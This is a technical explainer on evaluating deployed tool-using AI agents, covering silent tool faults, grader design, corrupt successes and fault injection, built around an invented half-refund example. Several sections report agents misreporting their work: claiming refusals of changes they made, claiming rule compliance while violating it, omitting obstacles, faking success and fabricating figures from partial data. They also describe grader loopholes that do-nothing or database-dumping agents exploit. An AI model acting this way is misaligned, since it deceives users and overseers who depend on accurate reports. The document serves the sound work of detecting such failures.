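# Evaluation loops for deployed tool-using agents: detecting a broken workflow and finding the fault

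## How a tool-using agent works and where its workflow can break

A tool-using agent is a language model that does a task by calling other software. It can query a database, search files, send an email or pay out money, and it uses the results to choose its next action. Companies use such agents to handle support requests, write code and search archives. An evaluation loop is the routine that the people responsible for an agent use to check whether it still does its job and to keep faults from coming back. All software needs a similar routine, but faults in agents are harder to notice because a broken agent often doesn't crash and instead writes a fluent but wrong answer from whatever its tools returned.

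### The agent cycle

A tool-using agent runs a short loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. The model can't run the tool itself, so the software makes the call, appends the tool's response to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

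Anthropic gives a worked example in the documentation for its agent kit. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On its first turn, the model asks to run the test suite, and the output shows three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth turn contains only text reporting the fix, so the run ends.

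The model's only input is its prompt, so it has to work without any fact that was never added or has since been removed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run nears that limit, both Codex and Anthropic's kit replace the older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

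The run also stops when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is right. Anthropic's kit labels a finished run as either a success or an error, such as reaching the limit on turns or spending. A run that ends normally with a confident false statement is labeled a success, because nothing in the cycle checks whether the final message is true. The message is also only part of what the agent produces, and Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine.

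### An invented example: the half refund

In this invented example, a shop runs a refund agent with four tools: `get_order` fetches an order, `get_policy` fetches the refund rules, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` writes to the customer. A customer returns four items costing $20, $40, $25 and $35, so the shop owes $120. But the developers recently changed how `get_order` splits its results into pages, and the tool now returns only the first two items, although its header still shows `item_count: 4`.

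| Step | Tool call | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` | `item_count: 4`, then two items, $20 and $40 |
| 2 | `get_policy` | The customer qualifies for a full refund |
| 3 | `issue_refund` for $60 | Payment accepted |
| 4 | `send_email` | Email sent, stating that the shop has made the full refund |

The customer is $60 short. No error appears anywhere.

The table is a much shortened trace. A full trace records all the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool responses and settings from one run. Each timed unit in a trace, such as the call to `get_order` or the model call before it, is called a span.

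The end state is what is true in the shop's systems when the run ends, here a $60 refund for a $120 return. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A grader is any code, model or person that scores all or part of a run, and whether anyone learns about the missing $60 depends on which grader is used. A grader that reads only the email will pass this run. So will one that adds up the items in the `get_order` response, since $20 and $40 make $60. Only a grader that checks the order records without relying on that response will fail it. A run that reaches the correct end state can still be a corrupt success, meaning that the agent got there by breaking a rule or misinforming the user.

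### The five layers

A layer is a part of the system that can contain the fault. The model is the trained network that turns a prompt into output. The harness is the software around it: the system prompt (the standing instructions), context management, tool wrappers, retry rules and settings. The model and harness together make up the agent. Tools are the functions the agent can call, and the environment is the data and systems it reads and changes through them. Graders are not part of the run, but they can also be wrong.

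A typical model fault is a wrong conclusion from correct information. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested agents on search results from a digitized historical archive in which documents and page scans have separate numbers. The user wanted a scan number, but the tool's output contained only a document number, which one version of the test labeled as such. Of 120 answers to the labeled version, 7 correctly reported that the scan number was missing. The rest gave the document number, or an identifier taken from a link, as the scan number.

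The same archive supplies a typical tool fault. Its date search fetched at most 20 documents and then opened its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920. Nothing in the output showed the model that documents were missing. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a stronger model can correct a misreading of an interface but cannot supply a fact about completeness that the interface leaves out. The refund case is milder because the model can compare the header with the list and see that they disagree. Tools that return wrong or partial data without an error are fairly common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research services for more records per page than they allow, and 6 sent back fewer records with a success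 code and no error.

Harness faults can look like the model getting worse. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to drop the model's older reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour idle. Because of a bug, the harness kept dropping it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

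A harness can also lose data that a tool returned correctly. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) covers 720 runs of one deployed harness, with 11,189 tool results. The harness truncated 3,827 of those results before they reached the model. Within the truncated results, one particular field reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls. If `get_order` had returned all four items and the harness had cut the response after the second, the model would have received the same two prices and could have refunded the same $60, but the repair would belong in the harness.

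Faults in the environment usually come from data that is wrong or left over from something else. If the shop's database listed the $40 item at $4, `get_order` would return the wrong price even though it was working correctly. During testing, leftovers from earlier runs can make results look better or worse than they should. Anthropic found that Claude did better than it should have on some internal tests because it could read the code history from previous attempts.

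Graders can also reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grading penalized "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes, and with a less constrained harness, the score was 95%. Because several things changed at once, the gain can't be credited to grading alone, but very little of the original shortfall was due to the model.

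It is harder to say how often the fault lies outside the model. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. No much more precise estimate is available, the strength of the evidence varies by topic, and the review concerns coding agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) draws on 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems and sorts them by agent component, which at least shows that developers find faults in several components.

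One failure can also involve more than one layer. The refund tool returned only two of the order's four items, the model didn't compare that list with the item count, and the harness had no rule to stop a payment based on an incomplete list. Changing any of the three might have prevented the short payment.

### Why uptime and error rates show nothing

Operators of online services usually watch a few general measures. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, recommends four: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the system is). On the day of the half refund, all four measures look normal. `get_order` answers at least as quickly as before, since it sends less data. The agent makes its usual four calls. Every call returns HTTP 200, the web's status code for success, so the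 error count stays at zero. The servers have plenty of spare capacity, and uptime is perfect.

Google's chapter counts a success code with the wrong content as an error. According to the chapter, only tests of the whole system can catch such cases, not counts of failed requests at the point where traffic enters. In practice, dashboards tend to track only the status code. *FailureAtlas* (2026) criticizes monitoring products such as Prometheus and Datadog for counting a well-formed response with an invented answer as a success. The criticism is a little unfair, because these products will record any number an engineer sends them. Somebody still has to work out the correct refund, compare it with the actual one, and send the result.

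Operators also can't rely on the response to show that something is wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) made four calls to one commercial data service, varying only how they spelled, formatted or omitted the search conditions. The service returned 28,417 results, then none, then 160,884 twice, each time with HTTP 200 and no error field. Agents don't reliably notice such faults either. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they detected a fault 32 percentage points less often when it came without an error message.

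If enough returns run to more than one page, the shop might eventually see its average refund drop, but by then it will have underpaid many customers.

### Why the same input can give different runs

Suppose a support worker spots the short payment and a developer runs the same request again. This time the model may compare the two items with `item_count: 4`, request the missing ones and refund $120, even though nobody has fixed anything.

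Part of the variation is deliberate. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each one, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the output often still varies between runs. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of the processors all affect responses, and that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning.

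Engineers can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, in which results do not depend on batch size. The mode slowed the system by 34.35% on average. A company that rents its model from another company may not have this option.

Tools and data also change between runs, and the agent cycle magnifies any differences. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent as a feedback loop in which each action changes what the model reads next, which changes the next action. A wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a fault has gone, and the number of reruns needed has to be worked out statistically.

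### From one failure to the next release

The evaluation loop has seven stages, and each depends on what the stage before it hands over.

| Stage | What people and software do | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save what happened during the run | A trace, with access to the end state |
| Check | Apply graders to the end state and the trace | A verdict and the evidence for it |
| Locate | Find where the run went wrong and which layer holds the fault | A step, a layer and a suspected cause |
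| Repair | Change that layer | A new version, and the failing case it should fix |
| Keep as a test | Save the case with its starting data and a grader | A regression test, which checks that the agent still does what it used to do |
| Compare versions | Run the old and new versions repeatedly on the saved tests | A decision whether to release |
| Watch live traffic | Check real runs after release | Suspicious new runs, whose traces start the loop again |

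In the refund example, the trace shows a header with a count of four items and a list containing only two. A check against the order records finds that the shop refunded $60 when it owed $120. Reviewers locate the fault at the first step, in the tool layer, and developers change `get_order` to return every page. They might also have the harness reject any list shorter than its stated count, a check that Dip and colleagues include among theirs. Such a harness repair doesn't change the model. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) lists prompt templates, tool specifications, configuration files and verification scripts among the things a harness repair can edit. The team saves the four-item order as a test that must end with $120 refunded, runs it many times on the old and new versions, releases the new one, and then monitors for other orders where the count and list don't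 match.

Jarmak treats evaluation and operation as a chain of dependencies, in which an early weakness can invalidate later conclusions. In this case, if the shop had stored only the agent's emails, reviewers would have had a satisfied-sounding message and no way to tell which step went wrong. If they had blamed the model's arithmetic, developers might have rewritten the prompt, rerun the case once, seen $120 by luck and released a shop that still loses half its orders.

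*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives rare figures on how well an evaluation loop works, drawn from eight weeks of incident reports on one production agent. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new silent failures, but they blocked 87% from recurring, a percentage that may not carry over to other systems. In this system, the best way to detect new failures was for a person to read the agent's output.

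## What checks of the final result catch and miss

The quickest way to check a run is to look at how it ended. A grader can read the agent's report of what it did, compare its answer's text with a known correct answer, or inspect the end state. In the half-refund case, only the end state reveals the error, and the grader must still know what to compare the $60 with.

### The agent's own report

The agent's final report takes no extra work to collect, and a busy user may read nothing else, but it is poor evidence of what happened. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so changing the harness can fix part of the problem.

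*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents follow a long handbook of rules while they work. In nearly every failed run, the agent ends by confidently stating that it followed the handbook, often citing the very sections it violated. Successful runs probably end the same way, and if so, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the statement about whether a run succeeded.

An agent can also report that it refused to do something it actually did. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared the database before and after each run for six model families. One family made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, and grading the transcript did not reveal this.

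How far to trust a report seems to depend on whether anything outside the model can contradict it. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the reasoning of software engineering agents overlooked their own errors in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Faked success, such as placeholder solutions or a forged passing check, turned up most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. (Agents also invent data after a tool fails, which the next section covers.)

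A grader can also rely on an agent's self-report unintentionally. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, removes duplicates and submits the result with a summary and a log. The official scorer compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent had declared, and gave credit for logging a retry, but never compared the records with the true ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. An empty file with a tidy summary scored 0.648, while correct records with a contradictory summary lost 0.398. The refund shop would repeat this mistake if its grader compared the amount in the agent's email with the amount in the `issue_refund` call, since both come from the agent and both would be $60.

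### The text of the answer

If the user asked for a fact, the evaluation should check the answer, usually by searching it for an expected string. This takes little compute but can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check that failed a correct run. The user wanted two reservations canceled and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two flights remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The check required "1628", so the run failed even though the database was right and the agent had made all five expected tool calls.

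The opposite error, passing a run that should fail, is easier to exploit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) documents it in two benchmarks. τ-bench is a widely used set of customer-service tasks in which one model plays the customer and the agent reads and changes a database under a written policy. In 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database will pass. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the right answer to some questions is "N/A", and the model judge accepted an empty reply to them.

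A text check also covers only the facts that someone thought to list. If the list is empty, the agent passes the check whatever it tells the customer.

### The end state and what to compare it with

Inspecting the end state is a large improvement over relying on the agent's account of what it did, but the result depends on what the check specifies. Here are four possible checks on the half refund.

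| Check on the end state | What the grader must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A refund exists with status `processed` | Nothing about the order | Pass |
| The refund is no more than $100 | A payment limit | Pass |
| The refund equals the total of the items that `get_order` returned | The tool's response | Pass |
| The refund equals the total in the order records | All four prices, read without using `get_order` | Fail |

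The first two checks come from an example grader that Anthropic published for a support agent, which requires a refund with status "processed" and limits the payment to $100. On this order, that grader would pass the wrong refund and fail the right one. Anthropic wrote the example for a different imaginary task, but a team that copied it would have an end-state check that misses the fault. The third check takes its reference value from the broken tool.

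In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested a minimal check that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. Im ran agents 2,160 times on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and two people labeled 120 of the runs. In 11 of the labeled runs, the agent made a change it should not have made. The check caught all 11, though the usual model judges passed nearly all of them.

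The two people also found 53 runs in which the agent's decision to change or not change the data was wrong. The minimal check caught 24 of these, while the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the whole database with a reference, caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs that the minimal check missed, a change was due and did happen, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The half refund is one such case, and the check "status = `processed`" is roughly equivalent to the minimal check.

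Comparing the whole database can also miss errors, because the reference may be produced with the agent's own tools. τ²-bench produces its reference by running a set of correct actions through the same functions that the agent calls. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that the airline's `cancel_reservation` function never frees the seats, a fault documented in a code comment. Both databases would then contain the same mistake and match. In the AgentDojo benchmark, a car rental tool reports the booking's end time in its success message but doesn't save it, so inspecting the database can't show whether the agent chose the right time.

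Zhu and colleagues give three rules for checks of this type. The reference should allow every end state that a correct run could produce. The check should cover both the data the agent was supposed to change and the data it should have left alone. The required state should be complex enough that a trivial action can't produce it by luck.

Developers can test the checks before testing any agent. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, requires a correct run to pass every check. It then tries about seven deliberately wrong runs per task, each of which must fail the checks written for it. In the benchmark, 92.8% of the checks catch at least one wrong run. For the refund shop, the wrong runs might pay $60, pay $120 twice, pay the wrong customer, or pay nothing and send the email anyway. The first three would pass a check for a processed refund, or only the first two if the check also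 looked at the customer's name, so the team would know within minutes that it needed a better check.

*CoworkerBench* also sets conditions for counting a failed check against the agent. The agent must have been able to know what was expected and able to do it, the check must separate right behavior from wrong, the situation must have arisen in that run, and the saved data must be enough to decide. The search for "1628" fails at least the condition that the agent could do what was expected, because no honest calculation gives that number.

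### The agent that does nothing

An end-state check can pass an agent that does nothing, and the best-known example comes from τ-bench. In some of its tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Such requests account for 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

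That was in July 2025. The maintainers have since repaired many of the tasks, but apparently not the rule that lets the empty agent pass. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard, lists known flaws in 24 of the original version's 50 airline tasks, including reference answers that cancel flights the policy forbids canceling. Princeton HAL now also offers a cleaned set of the other 26. *SABER* (2025) evaluated agents on a corrected version of the benchmark, and its analysis contributed to a larger repair. The maintainers' page, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes in the latest version, τ³-bench, including the removal of wrong expected actions and impossible constraints.

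The March 2026 release changed the scoring less than the tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the release added a model judge's check of written statements to the scoring of 112 retail tasks, but only 40 of those tasks contain any statements to check. Airline scoring still compares databases and searches for required text, so an agent that does nothing should still pass an airline task where the correct action is to refuse and no text is required.

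Anyone building a private test set can easily run an agent that does nothing through the whole set to see which tasks it passes. Each refusal task it passes should also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer the correct reason.

### Corrupt success

A database comparison can also pass a run in which the agent did plenty, some of it wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find such corrupt successes. It sorts everything an agent does into reads, which fetch information, writes, which change data, and communications, which are messages to the user. It then compares these with the policy and with the tool responses, using four integrity conditions:

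$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{policy compliance:}\quad I_{pc} &= \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ A_t \text{ satisfies } O^{ctx}]\\
\text{policy faithfulness:}\quad I_{pf} &= \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ \text{policy claims in } A^C_t \subseteq O^{ctx}]\\
\text{execution consistency:}\quad I_{ec} &= \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ \text{action claims in } A^C_t \leftrightarrow (A^R_t, A^W_t)]\\
\text{data faithfulness:}\quad I_{df} &= \mathbb{1}[\forall t:\ \text{data in } A^C_t \subseteq O^{sys}_{\le t}]
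\end{aligned}
$$

Here *t* is a step in the run and *A* is what the agent does at that step, with R, W and C marking reads, writes and communications. The *O* terms are the information the agent has been given, where "ctx" is the policy and tool descriptions and "sys" is the tool responses received so far. Each condition equals 1 if it holds at every step and 0 otherwise. Together, the conditions mean that the agent must obey the rules, state them correctly, report the actions it took and no others, and report only data it received.

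The method multiplies these four values by the benchmark's own verdict *U* and by two further conditions, which ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions:

$$
U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}
$$

Cao and colleagues used a gate that turns a success into a failure if any score is zero. They applied it to three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four trials per task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They report pass^4, the probability that an agent succeeds in all four trials of a task.

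| Model and tasks | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

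Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks before the gate was applied, but ranked below Kimi afterwards. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, though the kinds of failure have probably changed less.

Some of the missed errors are serious. Mistral told one customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got consent for that amount, and charged $209. The booking was correct, so the run passed. Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool response gave 23:00. GPT-5 looked up a customer who falsely claimed Gold membership, and the record listed the customer as "regular". It then passed the case to a human colleague with a note calling the customer a Gold member. In another run, Mistral agreed to a cancellation that the policy forbids and promised a $100 certificate, but the conversation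 ended before it called the tool. Because the database was unchanged, the run got full marks, as if the agent had refused.

The percentages should be treated with some caution. GPT-5 judged the policy, consistency and user-intent conditions, and it was also the best-performing of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, so the judge was usually right when it flagged a success. They did not read all the successes that the judge had cleared, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. They also checked a separate sample of 150 judgments by hand and confirmed 89%. The judge was given the benchmark's reference information, which a company checking live traffic wouldn't have.

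The gate is also strict, disqualifying a run for a vague statement about cancellation rules just as it does for an unauthorized charge. The paper itself suggests weighting violations by risk. The headline figures would be easier to interpret if they counted serious violations, such as the $209 charge, separately from minor ones, such as a loosely worded sentence.

The reading also turned up flaws in τ-bench. In one run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-5 refused and found a legitimate new booking for $186, which the customer accepted. But the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The run passed only because of this accident. A new booking would have met the task's written conditions, which required leaving the old reservation alone, but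 the database comparison would have failed the run for any change.

The four conditions might catch the half refund, because a careful judge could notice `item_count: 4` and decide that the agent had broken the full-refund rule. The $20 and the $40 both came from a tool response, and the agent paid the amount it had worked out and reported the payment. If `get_order` had also reported a count of two, all four conditions would hold. They check the agent's conduct against the tool responses, so they can't detect errors in those responses. Only *U* could do that, and it needs an independent reference.

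### Whether to grade the path

Corrupt successes suggest that graders should look at how the agent reached its result. However, Anthropic warns against requiring specific tool calls in a set order. It found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate, and it recommends that graders usually judge what the agent produced. It also mentions a flight-booking task from τ²-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the user.

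That example supports grading outcomes less than it first appears to. τ²-bench scores its airline tasks on the final database and required text, without requiring a particular sequence of calls. The check that rejected the better solution was therefore an outcome check that accepted only one outcome. The $186 booking would have failed for the same reason. A check of the end state can be just as brittle as a check of the path when its author allows for only one good result. The airline might also object to a loophole that benefits the customer, and could reasonably call the same run a corrupt success.

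A common response to the brittleness problem is to check only the conditions that every valid path must meet. For example, the refund agent must retrieve the number of items given in `item_count` before it pays anything, but it can fetch the pages in any order or get the missing prices from another tool. Anthropic's example grader partly takes this approach by requiring an identity check, a refund and a confirmation in addition to checking the end state.

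The best evidence that this can work comes from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). It describes rules of this kind written for the τ² airline tasks, with a harness that refused any call that broke one. When the 49 changes in the reference solutions were replayed in order, the rules blocked none of them. In live runs, the harness refused 33 calls across 24 runs, including 14 ineligible cancellations. The share of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 percentage points, and the success rate rose by 15.

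A test can enforce a required order with a condition, without fixing the whole sequence of actions. For example, in the reference solution, the agent upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes the flights. A live agent tried to change the flights first, and the harness refused because the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket. A rule that checks the cabin class at the moment of the change is enough to enforce this order.

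This works less well when the instructions contain nonessential rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for rule violations in τ² runs that had received perfect scores. In Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Another 11 were sums done without the required calculator, including a correct one, $248 + $259 = $507. Failing these runs would bring back the brittleness that Anthropic complains about, because the system prompt would become the fixed path.

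Skipped checks are harder to dismiss, because an agent that skips one may still get the right result by luck. For example, it might cancel a booking without confirming that the customer is eligible, and the customer happens to be. The final state doesn't show that the check was skipped, and the next customer may not be eligible. Im cites an audit of the τ² airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data involved a policy violation even though the final state was right.

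People don't always agree on what a policy requires. Im's two annotators read the same policy and agreed on whether a run complied with it 65% of the time, which rose to 74% after they met to align their criteria. None of the four graders that Im tested on the full set of runs judged compliance better than a rule that labels every run compliant. Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into a test on individual events in the trace and separately marking the parts that need interpretation.

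The reply to Anthropic settles how to write a path check, but not which rules should have one. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, uses the example of an agent that searches a catalog before fetching an item, when its contract permits only the fetch. The product description is still correct, so the workflow's owner has to decide whether the extra search is acceptable and write that decision into the test. An owner who pays for each search, or worries about what the agent might read, could sensibly fail the run.

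It probably makes sense for most teams to compare the whole end state with an independent reference where one exists, and to add a few conditions that must hold before money moves or data changes. Other departures from the expected path can go to a reviewer without failing the run. The conditions matter most for live traffic, where usually nobody has worked out the right answer in advance. The rule about `item_count` would stop the half refund without anyone knowing that the shop owed $120. But it relies on a correct count from `get_order`, which could miscount the items as well as lose two of them.

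## Tool calls that return wrong data without an error

`get_order` returned half an order with a success code, and the refund agent paid out the total for that half. Such mistakes are hard to study in live traffic because often nobody knows that a tool went wrong. Researchers therefore break a tool on purpose and record what the agent does next. Engineers used this method, called fault injection, on hardware and ordinary software long before anyone built agents.

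### How to inject a fault

To reproduce the half refund, a developer would do the following.

1. Wrap the tool. A short program sits between the agent and `get_order` and passes calls one way and responses the other.
2. Choose the call and the fault. The wrapper might wait for the first `get_order` call about this order and delete every item after the second.
3. Decide what a retry returns. A transient fault, such as a timeout, may clear when the agent calls again. A persistent fault stays, so the agent has to find another route or report that it can't finish.
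4. Run the agent several times without the fault, to see how it does when nothing is wrong.
5. Run it with the fault, from the same starting data, and compare the end state and final message with the correct ones and with the clean runs.

The agent may never make the call that triggers the wrapper. In Kraishan's experiments for *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two of the faults targeted a particular tool and fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. Kraishan left the other trials out of the analysis. Before data collection, a self-test in Kraishan's software confirmed on every task that clean runs stayed clean, each fault fired exactly once, and a corrupted response left the underlying data intact.

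*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a stricter comparison that holds every tool response constant except the faulty one. Any difference between the two runs comes from the fault or from the model's randomness. A developer can also replay the same fault after a repair.

### Wrong answers from partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases, a local web server and a command line. They injected nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. Retrying cleared transient faults half the time and never cleared persistent ones, but every task had another route to the right answer.

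The researchers sorted the final answers into three groups. A correct answer could come from any valid workaround. In an honest failure, the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In a fabrication, it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Fabrications also included sums that an agent calculated correctly from incomplete rows. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the tool had returned only half of them and the true figure was $48,750. The half refund would also count as a fabrication.

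DeepSeek-V4 had the highest rate of correct recovery, at 68% of faulted runs, and the lowest rate of fabrication, at 6%. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest recovery rate, at 19%, and the highest fabrication rate, at 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 63% of runs but fabricated in 19%. Some of these wrong answers would have occurred without any fault, particularly from the smallest model. The type of fault also made a large difference.

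| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% fabrication rate is probably too low because it includes runs where the data wasn't damaged. The partial-data fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the response had only one row. If none of those 84 runs ended in fabrication, the rate among the other 223 was about 56%.

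When agents were denied permission, by contrast, they rarely got the answer but mostly admitted that they hadn't. DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9% when it was allowed to change the file permissions itself. In a company's systems, changing permissions to get the answer could easily be a corrupt success.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. Their analysis supports a weaker claim, since fault type accounts for about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model for about 4%, and most of the variance comes from something else.

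### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate through a mechanism they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. This differs from the explanation one might expect, that agents fabricate after repeated failures, when they are running out of steps.

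They tested this by counting retries. Under persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they repeated a visibly failing call no more than once, 11.9% when they repeated it twice, and 7.0% when they repeated it three or more times. Most runs in that last group ended in an honest failure. This counts against the idea that agents fabricate after long struggles, but it is weaker evidence for silent ingestion than it looks, because a partial response never visibly fails and so partial-data runs are counted in the lowest retry group whatever the agent did.

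The researchers therefore counted repeats of the faulted call separately for partial and malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Repeating it probably wouldn't have helped much here, because both faults would have damaged the data again.

A better test kept the tool, the call and the retry rule fixed and changed only the content of the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the response contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was a notice that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the notice, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in about a third of runs in both cases.

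Written reasoning seems to reduce fabrication. Without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while correct recovery barely changed. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but the rate on partial data was 40%, no better than the 38% without the instruction, perhaps because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

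These results depend on a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which compared each answer with the known correct one. On a sample of 216 runs, two other Claude models agreed on 94% of these three-way grades, with a κ of 0.91. (κ is 0 when graders agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) When the same two models had to name the behavior, such as a retry loop or a drift from the goal, they agreed only 67% of the time, with a κ of 0.58. Agreement among three models from one company doesn't prove the grades are right, and correcting for a judge's errors requires human labels.

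### Whether agents notice

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. Three of the four fault types produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A model judge read the call, the response and the agent's next words, and decided whether the agent had treated the response as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault.

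Agents reacted in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reacted in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. Some of the reactions to wrong values would therefore have happened anyway, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values.

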